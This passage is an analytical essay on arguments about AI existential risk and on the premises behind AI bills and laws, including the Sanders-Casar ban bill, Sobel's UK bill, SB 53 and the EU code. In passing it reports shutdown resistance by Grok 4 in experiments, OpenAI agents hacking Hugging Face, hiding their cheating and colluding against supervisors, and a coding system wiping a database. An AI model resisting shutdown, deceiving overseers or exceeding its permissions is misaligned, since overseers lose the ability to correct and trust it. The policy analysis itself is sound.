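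Another possible explanation is that sceptics haven't come across the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, when that is the share who said they knew it at least fairly well. Despite this unfamiliarity, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which means many respondents hold something like the idea without knowing the term.

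Field found that answers clustered around two views of AI, as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Miotti and Kaplan fit these views almost perfectly. Experts who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold the tool view, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with those concepts. The evidence for this is thin, because familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the concepts. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

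Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect. A short excerpt is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views. Unfamiliarity can't be the main explanation, at least for people like them.

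### The argument that existential risk is a distraction

Critics of regulation, and some supporters of different regulation, argue that talk of existential risk diverts attention from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms, and the conclusion is that it does distract from them.

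They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. As for politicians, in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

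This reconstruction is slightly unfair to the critics because it requires all four effects, when any one could be enough to cause a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues reduce this problem by examining the effects separately, and they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning biased data might help with present harms but do nothing about existential risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that warnings of catastrophe did not reduce the public's concern about immediate harms, and that people were much more concerned about those harms than about existential ones. The experiments don't rule out that such warnings distract legislatures.

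Even if the distraction were real, the case for a government rejecting a given demand would need two more premises: that the demand takes time or money from work on present harms, and that the work it displaces is worth more. A duty to report serious incidents might help with both kinds of harm, but a treaty negotiation that occupied a department for years might not.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that people will have many chances to intervene before AI becomes dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". As an argument against worrying, this needs the unstated premise that people will refrain from building it. Miotti's treaty is meant to make that premise true, so anyone persuaded by Pinker has some reason to support a ban, or at least a rule requiring someone to decide whether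 to build it.

### The motives of people who warn

Kaplan suggests that the alarm about Mythos is free publicity for Anthropic before it sells shares to the public. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the broader charge that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation. The full argument is that companies gain from warnings about AI and would issue them whether or not they were true, so the warnings are not evidence of danger.

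The middle premise is usually unstated and hard to establish. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries played down the dangers of their products. An AI company might gain by exaggerating the danger, because a dangerous product sounds powerful, or by reassuring people, because frightened voters want regulation. If a commercial motive can explain a warning and a reassurance equally well, it doesn't help much in judging either one.

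Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one should ignore the companies' warnings, not that the danger is unreal. Manufacturers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Inferring a false premise from a bad motive requires assuming that the companies' word is the only evidence, and there are also experiments, documented incidents and the arguments themselves.

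Motive matters when a premise rests on someone's word. Miotti supports the claim that superintelligence could cause extinction largely by citing people who have said so, including company heads, and readers can reasonably ask what those people gain by saying it. Their statements deserve less weight than those of someone who loses by speaking, such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. If Miotti had given a proof or an experiment instead, his sources' finances would not matter.

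The same test applies to people who play down the risk. Nick Clegg argued for concentrating on AI's current problems while he was an executive at Meta, which would have had to obey stricter rules. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Uuk's affiliation is a good reason to check whether the paper treats its opponents fairly, as with the four effects, but it doesn't justify rejecting the paper's conclusions without reading it.

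The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that attacks on the character of people who warn are irrelevant unless they affect the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay, the engineers' managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price argues more generally that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone dismissing an existential risk therefore has to meet a very high standard of proof.

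That seems right as a rule about what to investigate, but it doesn't establish which demand to accept. Delaying a shuttle launch by a few days does little harm, while a worldwide ban could do a great deal, so imposing one mistakenly could also have serious consequences.

### The race with China

Many opponents of restrictions argue that if the United States slows down, China will win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the strongest version, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work:

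1. Building AGI soon is feasible.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.
3. A nation's security depends on who gains that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing or probably will.

The first two are contested forecasts about very powerful AI, much like those in Miotti's case. A politician who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction can't consistently use this version of the race argument. In a weaker version, AI brings ordinary economic and military benefits, but then coming second is a disadvantage rather than a catastrophe, and some delay for safety is easier to accept.

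Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with points, whose order matters more than their size. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

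Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit. It leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives, and makes it harder to stop when tests reveal a problem. It could also tempt the losing side to start a war, or destabilize nuclear deterrence, for example if AI helped one side locate the other's submarines. Some of these dangers would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the value of a race between the two countries from 2 points to 1.

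That change isn't enough to defeat the argument, because one point is still better than none and each country therefore does better by racing. The conclusion changes if a race between the two is worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility, since extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. A country would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

It also changes if racing alone is worth less than 3, because then each country does best to hold back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think the prize is smaller than it looks. AI may advance in small steps, none of them decisive. A rival could also sabotage the data centres or steal the leading model, since no AI company is likely to be able to keep a determined state out soon. They also argue that cooperation and deterrence can influence whether a rival races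 at all, so whether the fourth assumption holds depends partly on what each country chooses to do.

Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in superintelligence amounts to a different set of points. If nobody can control the system, building it first brings disaster instead of a prize, and there is no dilemma. Whether the race argument works against his treaty therefore depends heavily on the same contested premise as the treaty itself, that people could not control what they built. A government unsure about this would also have to consider its rival's beliefs, because a rival confident of keeping control would still want to race.

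The race argument has much less force against demands that barely slow anyone down. An opponent who uses it against a duty to publish safety tests must also claim that publication would delay American companies enough to lose them the lead, or would give useful secrets to China. A legislator can ask for evidence of either claim without taking a view on AGI.

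## Finding the premises in the wording of bills and laws

Supporters of a bill often make claims that it doesn't need, and they may never state some of the premises it depends on. Courts and regulators will apply the text, so it is worth reading separately from the speeches.

For each clause, the reader asks what must be true for it to be useful. Suppose a town requires a muzzle on every dog that weighs more than 30 kilograms. The rule helps only if heavy dogs bite more often or do more damage, and if their owners comply. It can help even if some heavy dogs are harmless. The rule will restrict a gentle Newfoundland and miss a vicious terrier, but these errors are tolerable because a muzzle is a small imposition. If the town planned to put heavy dogs down, it would need much better evidence that weight predicts danger.

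Different kinds of clause tend to need different premises:

- A definition needs the things it covers to share whatever makes the rule worthwhile.
- A threshold needs the chosen number to rise and fall with the danger.
- A trigger needs an event that can happen and that somebody will notice in time.
- A duty needs people who are able to perform it, and a harm that shrinks when they do.
- A penalty needs conduct bad enough to deserve it, and people who can tell beforehand that they are about to break the law.

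The findings at the start of a bill are a poor guide to these premises. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises an earlier bill from Sanders. The bill's findings quote the 2023 pause letter's question about whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its operative provisions prohibit building new AI data centres. To enforce the ban, an inspector would only have to recognise a data centre, and a legislator who thought loss of control was a fantasy could vote for the bill because of electricity prices.

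### Two definitions in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026 is still in committee. It defines superintelligence in two ways and bans any system that meets either definition. One, which I will call the performance test, compares a system's abilities with people's. The other, the disempowerment test, covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity.

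The sponsors have described the performance test in several ways. Their September 3 statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary that Sanders and Casar issued that day also covered systems that only matched people, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, dropped both additions. A court would apply the bill itself, which, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

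The words "or tasks" could matter, because anyone can lengthen or shorten a list of tasks. These descriptions also leave open which humans a model is compared with. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 70 of them but the best specialist at only 15. The model is illegal if the law means average adults but legal if it means specialists.

The sponsors' main reason for the ban is the risk of losing control of AI. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But control isn't part of the performance test. The test can prevent loss of control only if high capability itself brings a serious danger that people can't control the system. A system that outperformed people in medicine,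 law and engineering, but only answered questions and shut down whenever anyone told it to, would still meet the test, and building it would be illegal. Such a system might well produce the "medical breakthroughs" from AI that Casar told the same reporters he was excited about.

Supporters of the ban can reply with the weaker premise that nobody can tell in advance which very capable systems would be benign. Someone who can't tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones has good reason to avoid them all, even though many are safe. This is a better argument than the claim that every superhuman system would escape. However, it depends on the quality of present tests, which could improve, while the ban is permanent.

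Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) uses similar words to define what officials should examine. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme, which must assess systems that could match or exceed human cognition across most domains and that might modify themselves to get around human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. If superhuman systems proved easy to control, the programme would have spent time and money on reassuring results, while the ban would have prevented people from having those systems.

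The disempowerment test depends on different premises. Its definition specifies the danger directly, so it doesn't matter whether high performance brings danger. A system qualifies by what it could do, whatever its goals, so it also doesn't matter whether capable systems tend to seek power. If no AI could ever disempower humanity, this part of the ban, correctly applied, would cover no systems and impose very little burden.

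The disempowerment test does need a way to measure the capability, which nobody can test directly. Officials would have to test component skills, such as breaking into networks, deceiving people and raising money, and then judge whether those skills together were enough. That judgement depends on a theory of how a takeover would happen, so measuring the capability still relies on a contested premise.

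The capability also depends on a system's surroundings. An AI that could overwhelm today's governments might fail against governments defended by other AI systems. A fairly modest AI might be able to overwhelm a government if an ambitious general supplied the army, and the published definitions don't settle whether that AI has the capability.

One change during September narrowed the test considerably. The early summary included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", while the later release covers only overthrowing it. A program that sent out convincing false voting instructions might undermine a government with no chance of disempowering humanity.

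### The pause, the warning signs and the penalties

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan reports that the official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a ban.

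Concerns about the three abilities depend on quite different premises. A model that helps terrorists design a pathogen is dangerous whether or not superintelligence is possible. On self-modification, Casar says in the September 23 release that the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Self-modification is most worrying if it could lead to runaway recursive self-improvement. If the gains from each round shrank quickly, it would mostly save engineers' time.

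Deception is the hardest to justify as a precursor to superintelligence. An ordinary chatbot can write a scam letter, so a literal ban on the capacity to deceive would cover many products already on sale. An ability that common can't be a sign that superintelligence is near. The drafters may have meant something narrower, such as a model deceiving its own developers, in which case the clause should be limited to that.

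The statement that Gizmodo quotes lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities that would make a system illegal, but the summary from the same day lists it among those that companies would remove under the new agency's supervision. Grok 4, which often kept working in the shutdown experiments, would therefore be illegal under the statement, while under the summary its developer would have to remove the behaviour. That requirement assumes that developers know how to do so. The experiments give this some support, since clear instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour, although an instruction is easier to override than a change in training.

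The pause would cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

For these systems, the premise is that rules and inspection can make the danger tolerable. The permanent ban presupposes that they can't do this for superintelligence. Both premises could be true if inspection stops working above some level of ability, but the performance test's threshold would then have to be near that level. Although human performance is a natural landmark for people, there is no obvious reason why inspection should fail there and not far below or above it.

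The condition for ending the pause doesn't measure danger. A Congress hostile to AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund staff, and a president keen on AI could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules. The clause will work as intended only if the people carrying it out share its purpose.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These powers are useful against a system that people can still control, such as one that inspectors find during training, but an order to a developer would achieve little if its system had already escaped. The destruction clause therefore assumes that at least some superintelligent systems will stay under control long enough for someone to delete them. That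 assumption is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that superintelligence can't be controlled, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that nobody should rely on controlling it.

The penalties reach 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors compare them with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that people including certain company decision-makers could go to prison for reckless violations. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Someone building a bomb knows it is a bomb, but a developer may not know until after training whether a model beats people in most domains. This unpredictability strengthens the case for caution, but it also makes it harder to convict anyone who wasn't cautious.

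### Alex Sobel's bill and power over the state

Sobel's UK bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security, without mentioning the system's intelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, covers any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a nearly identical definition from the version Sobel introduced, though other clauses may have changed since ControlAI's draft.

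This definition would allow a highly capable medical system that couldn't threaten any of these authorities, but it might ban a hacking program that could only shut down police communications. It is closer to the disempowerment test in the American bill than to the performance test. It should be somewhat easier to apply than the disempowerment test, because a government can test a system's attacks on copies of its own networks, while no comparable test exists for disempowering humanity.

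The definition doesn't presuppose misalignment either. A perfectly obedient system qualifies if its owner could use it to defeat the army. The kill switch amendment that ControlAI supported in March, however, covers only systems that can act autonomously and escape oversight, which might exclude an obedient one. ControlAI has promoted both definitions, but only the amendment's depends on the idea of AI acting by itself.

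The clauses on "precursor skills" rely more on theory. The draft describes these as skills in which improvement is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. A minister would have to restrict four of them: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. The list closely resembles the means that agents are supposed to pursue under instrumental convergence.

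Any government would worry about an AI that could attack networks by itself, but not every government would necessarily worry about one that could make money by itself. An agent could have the financial skill if it ran an online shop unsupervised and earned enough to rent its own servers. Restricting such an agent makes sense only if commercial independence is a real step towards power over the state.

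The draft then makes that premise a rule of evidence. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence, which is a crime if done intentionally. If prosecutors allege recklessness instead, the court must presume a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever the accused's work has materially improved such a skill. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently, but not that improving the skill brings superintelligence closer. This presumption doesn't expressly allow "evidence to the contrary", although a neighbouring one does. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

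The treatment of safety measures also depends on a contested premise. A court deciding whether someone was reckless must consider the precautions they took beyond the required ones, but not precautions meant to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent its development. A company that had found a reliable way to control superintelligence would get no credit for it. This exclusion is reasonable if no such method can exist, or if superintelligence would be unacceptable even under control. If reliable control is possible and would make superintelligence acceptable, the clause discourages research that people need.

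The draft also prohibits automated AI research, with the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. The offence applies when AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and determine or materially influence its aims, designs or methods, without a person approving these before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI write all its code as long as someone gave that approval. Approval from an engineer who signed off forty designs a day without understanding them would satisfy the wording but do little to slow an intelligence explosion.

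One clause requires ministers to set out their premises. Before prescribing precautions against precursor skills, the minister must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". In it, the minister must describe the threats, explain how each precaution would reduce them, and give evidence or reasoning that the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary. The minister must review the assessment at least every six months. Other legislatures could usefully copy this clause. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover the ban on automated research or the presumption about precursor skills, which rest on some of the most contested premises in the draft.

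The emergency power depends on much less theory. The minister could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, renewable, if a precursor skill had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The company need not have broken any law. A model that was very good at breaking into networks would be a risk whether it acted by itself or for a criminal. A power like this is probably closer to the narrower measures that Figueiredo reported the government had left room for.

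### SB 1047 and the use of size as a threshold

California's SB 1047 applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

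Before training began, developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered only the models and derivatives they controlled. If a model had copied itself to somebody else's computers, the duty would not have applied to the copy. The clause would have been more useful against criminals misusing a model on the developer's own servers, so its value didn't depend on models trying to escape.

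In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom mainly objected to the threshold. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions of large models, regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

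Newsom rejected the premise that a model's size is a good guide to its danger. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules informed by evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing. A veto message contains only the reasons a governor is willing to publish, and companies had lobbied hard against the bill. Still, it is a mistake to cite the veto as a rejection of the theory of misaligned AI.

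That premise gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss models trained with less computing that are as capable as the ones it was written for.

Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because covering a harmless model by mistake does much less harm under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's technology department must also review the definitions every year.

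Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can argue that it doesn't, but must assess and reduce the risks if that argument fails. Under the American ban bill, work on a model of that size would stop. Justifying the bill therefore requires a much closer connection between size and danger than justifying the EU rule does.

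### Loss of control in the rules already adopted

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises when the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

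Evading control is therefore not a catastrophic risk by itself. A model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else would not qualify unless mass harm was a foreseeable result. As with the similar clause in the FRONTIER Act, the premise is only that such an event is possible enough to plan for. Careless engineering could cause it even if the model had no tendency to seek power.

The law goes somewhat further for models that companies use in-house. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The premise is that a model might do serious harm before anyone outside the company can use it.

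Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on these details. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the clause on loss of control would probably not apply, but the clause on deception might. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This happened in a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff. OpenAI could still argue that the incident didn't materially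 increase the risk of a catastrophe. The clause is useful only if companies notice such behaviour and judge it honestly, and OpenAI's staff missed the collusion for weeks.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm to cover weapons and crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, but it had no separate clause on evading control. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording describes observable behavior and doesn't depend on a theory of why the model did it. The bill also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

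Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law drops the prohibition on release and adopts most of California's definitions, including the one on evading control. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It refers to loss of control more directly than the earlier version did, although its duties depend less on that risk.

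The EU's code of practice is the most explicit about theory. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "power-seeking behaviour".

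The code says that loss of control *may* emerge from these, and it requires companies to investigate. That doesn't necessarily mean Europe has adopted a contested philosophical argument. Thorstad could accept the duty to investigate without conceding that a wide range of agents would disempower humanity. The premise becomes more important if an assessment goes badly, because signatories have agreed not to proceed with a model whose risks they can't show to be acceptable. A company that can't measure power-seeking reliably might then delay a safe model, or release a dangerous one after a test that proved little.

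The table lists the main clauses with the premise each presupposes. The last column assumes that this premise is false.

| Clause | Premise presupposed | What the clause would still do if the premise were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: performance test | Very capable systems bring a serious danger of loss of control, or nobody can tell which of them are safe. | Stop owners from gaining power through such systems, at the cost of their benefits |
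| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: disempowerment test | Officials can recognise the capability before anyone uses it. | Deter companies from openly trying to build such a system |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause at 10^25 operations | The amount of computing used in training is a good guide to danger. | Delay large models, whether safe or dangerous, and give officials time to write rules |
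| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: self-modification as a precursor | AI that improves itself could quickly become superintelligent. | Keep people responsible for changes to a system, at the cost of slower research |
| Sobel's bill: definition of superintelligence | AI could overpower or get around the authorities that protect the state. | Almost nothing, since no system would meet the definition |
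| Sobel's bill: presumption about precursor skills | Improving these skills brings superintelligence closer. | Discourage tools for hacking and weapons design, but also harmless agents that earn money |
| Sobel's bill: no credit for managing the risks of superintelligence | No method of control would make superintelligence acceptable. | Discourage superintelligence in general, while penalising developers who could control it |
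| SB 1047: full shutdown | A model might act dangerously by itself. | Let developers stop criminals from misusing models on the developers' own servers |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: evading control | A model might foreseeably cause mass harm after evading control. | Add some unnecessary planning, with the clauses on weapons and crime unaffected |
| SB 53: reports of deception | A model might deceive its developer in a way that reveals a greater catastrophic risk. | Produce few or no reports, with other incidents still reportable |
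| EU code of practice: loss of control | Loss of control is possible enough to justify testing for it. | Produce evidence that models are controllable, at the cost of the tests |

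## Testing whether a demand survives without the premise

A demand can presuppose a contested premise and still be justified for other reasons. One can look for those reasons with the removal test, which involves deleting the premise and checking what the remaining premises still support.

The analyst first writes the demand down precisely enough that a company could tell whether it was complying, then removes the contested premise and any other premise supported only by it. The analyst then checks whether other grounds support the same demand, such as misuse, cyberattacks, accidents and the concentration of power. The analyst should ideally test these grounds separately and then together. They may support the whole demand, only a weaker version of it, or neither.

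Deleting a premise is different from assuming that it is false. Someone who crosses "it may rain" off a list of reasons to take a coat hasn't predicted a dry day. This matters most for strict demands. If we knew that capable AI would never seek power, a halt to training would look worse than the removal test suggests, because the halt would prevent systems that were safer and therefore worth more. Deleting a theory about what capable systems tend to do also leaves the observations in place, such as the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

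### Three demands without the power-seeking premise

The table shows what happens to three common demands when we remove the premise that capable AI systems will tend to seek power in ways their developers did not intend.

| Demand | Best remaining grounds | What it loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report serious incidents. | Misuse, cyberattacks, accidents | Almost nothing | Survives whole |
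| Outside experts must test leading models before release, and a regulator can refuse permission. | Misuse, cyberattacks | Power-seeking as a reason to refuse, and some testing during training | Survives in a weaker form |
| Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. | Concentration of power | The case for a halt with no end date | Falls, though a pause with a specific end might survive |

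The risk of misuse justifies most of the duty to report incidents. If criminals get one company's model to write malware, a report lets other companies check whether theirs would do the same. Accidents also justify the duty. The coding system that wiped a company's production database probably wasn't seeking power, but a report would help anyone about to give a similar system the same permissions. The risk of concentrated power adds little support, because a company that used an obedient system to gain influence wouldn't regard that as an incident.

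Some advocates have reached this demand without the premise. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares the assumptions behind five American proposals. One of them, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, comes from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, and focuses on consumer protection, civil rights and competition. It is the only one of the five that doesn't rely on identifying risks from the most advanced AI before they turn into harm, but it still asks companies to report serious risks swiftly. Arnold and Toner want a public system for tracking incidents, backed by investigators, as in aviation, and people can support that without believing that AI will become hostile.

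The fear of weapons alone can justify testing before release. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed a framework that would give developers tiered licences, depending on how a model did in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Hacking ability is a similar reason to test before release, since testers can measure it before criminals get the model. The risk of accidents justifies a different kind of test. A model's safety in a hospital depends on the data it receives there and on who checks its advice, so a trial in the hospital would reveal more than a general examination before release.

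Concern about concentration of power barely supports this demand, because a company could keep its most powerful model for itself and never ask to release it. Licensing might even concentrate power further. Narayanan and colleagues warn that a licensing regime must not make it too hard for less established firms to get a licence.

Without the premise, there is less reason to start testing while a model is still in training, or to refuse permission because the model seems inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Some reason remains, since leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but that evidence supports further investigation better than refusal. Four of the five proposals also make a practical assumption unrelated to AI's goals, that enough capable outside auditors exist. Research cited by Narayanan and colleagues, however, found that auditors often lacked independence and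 worked to poorly scoped standards. Arnold and Toner suggest a public body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

The halt is the hardest of the three to defend on other grounds. It would keep more capable models away from criminals, but so would guarding those models better or not releasing them. It would also leave existing models in use. Misuse justifies a halt only if no safeguard could keep a more capable model out of the wrong hands, and that premise is contested too. The same is true of cyberattacks, with the complication that defenders also use these models.

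An accident could justify a halt if it might be too large to recover from. *Keep The Future Human*, a campaign essay, describes one such accident that doesn't require AI to seek power: AI could become, or create, software worms that copy themselves, evolve and disrupt networks around the world. The essay gives a better reason for a halt when it warns that governments or private interests could use AI for mass surveillance and manipulation to control a population. Testing would help little against this, because the system would be doing what its owner wanted.

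But a halt on models above a set size would also protect the lead of whoever already had the largest ones, and the government enforcing it might exempt its own army. Limits on what people may do with AI would address the danger more directly. Anyone who still prefers a halt has to argue that an owner with a powerful enough system could ignore such limits, which may be true but is hard to show.

Misuse, accidents and concentration of power may not justify a pause separately, but together they make a reasonable case for one with a specific end, for example until companies can protect their models from theft. They make only a weak case for an indefinite halt, unless the analyst replaces the deleted premise with another contested one. The analyst should record any such substitution, because otherwise the demand will seem less dependent on disputed claims than it is.

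A demand that does not survive this test may still be right. If the deleted premise is true, the halt may be the only one of the three demands that is strict enough.

### Removing the weight of future generations

Many arguments about existential risk also include the moral premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. On this premise, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because an enormous number of people would never get to live. People who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future are called longtermists.

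In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley, who proved the theorem about off buttons, ask how much spending is justified without this premise. Both are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think the premise is a poor basis for government policy because many people reject it and because it "overshoots", justifying extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that took it seriously might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, and voters would remove it at the next election.

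Shulman and Thornley replace it with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since there are fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one. They estimate that a ten-year programme of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.

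The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million. Shulman and Thornley assume, cautiously, that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years, and they discount it at 7% a year:

(181,500 × $7 million) / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

That is well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worthwhile even if the government counted only the benefit to them.

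The least well-supported number is the 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, which is modest but still a guess.

Of the roughly $320 billion of spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. They show that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if those measures only prevented pandemics about as bad as COVID-19, an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. They give no comparable argument for the AI measures. For the risk from AI, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century, and their brief explanation of it is mostly about misaligned systems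 that conceal their goals and later seize control. Without that risk, their estimate of the total risk over the century falls from 17% to about 8%. Someone who rejects both contested premises would therefore still have good reason to fund the pandemic measures, but would need a separate argument for the AI ones.

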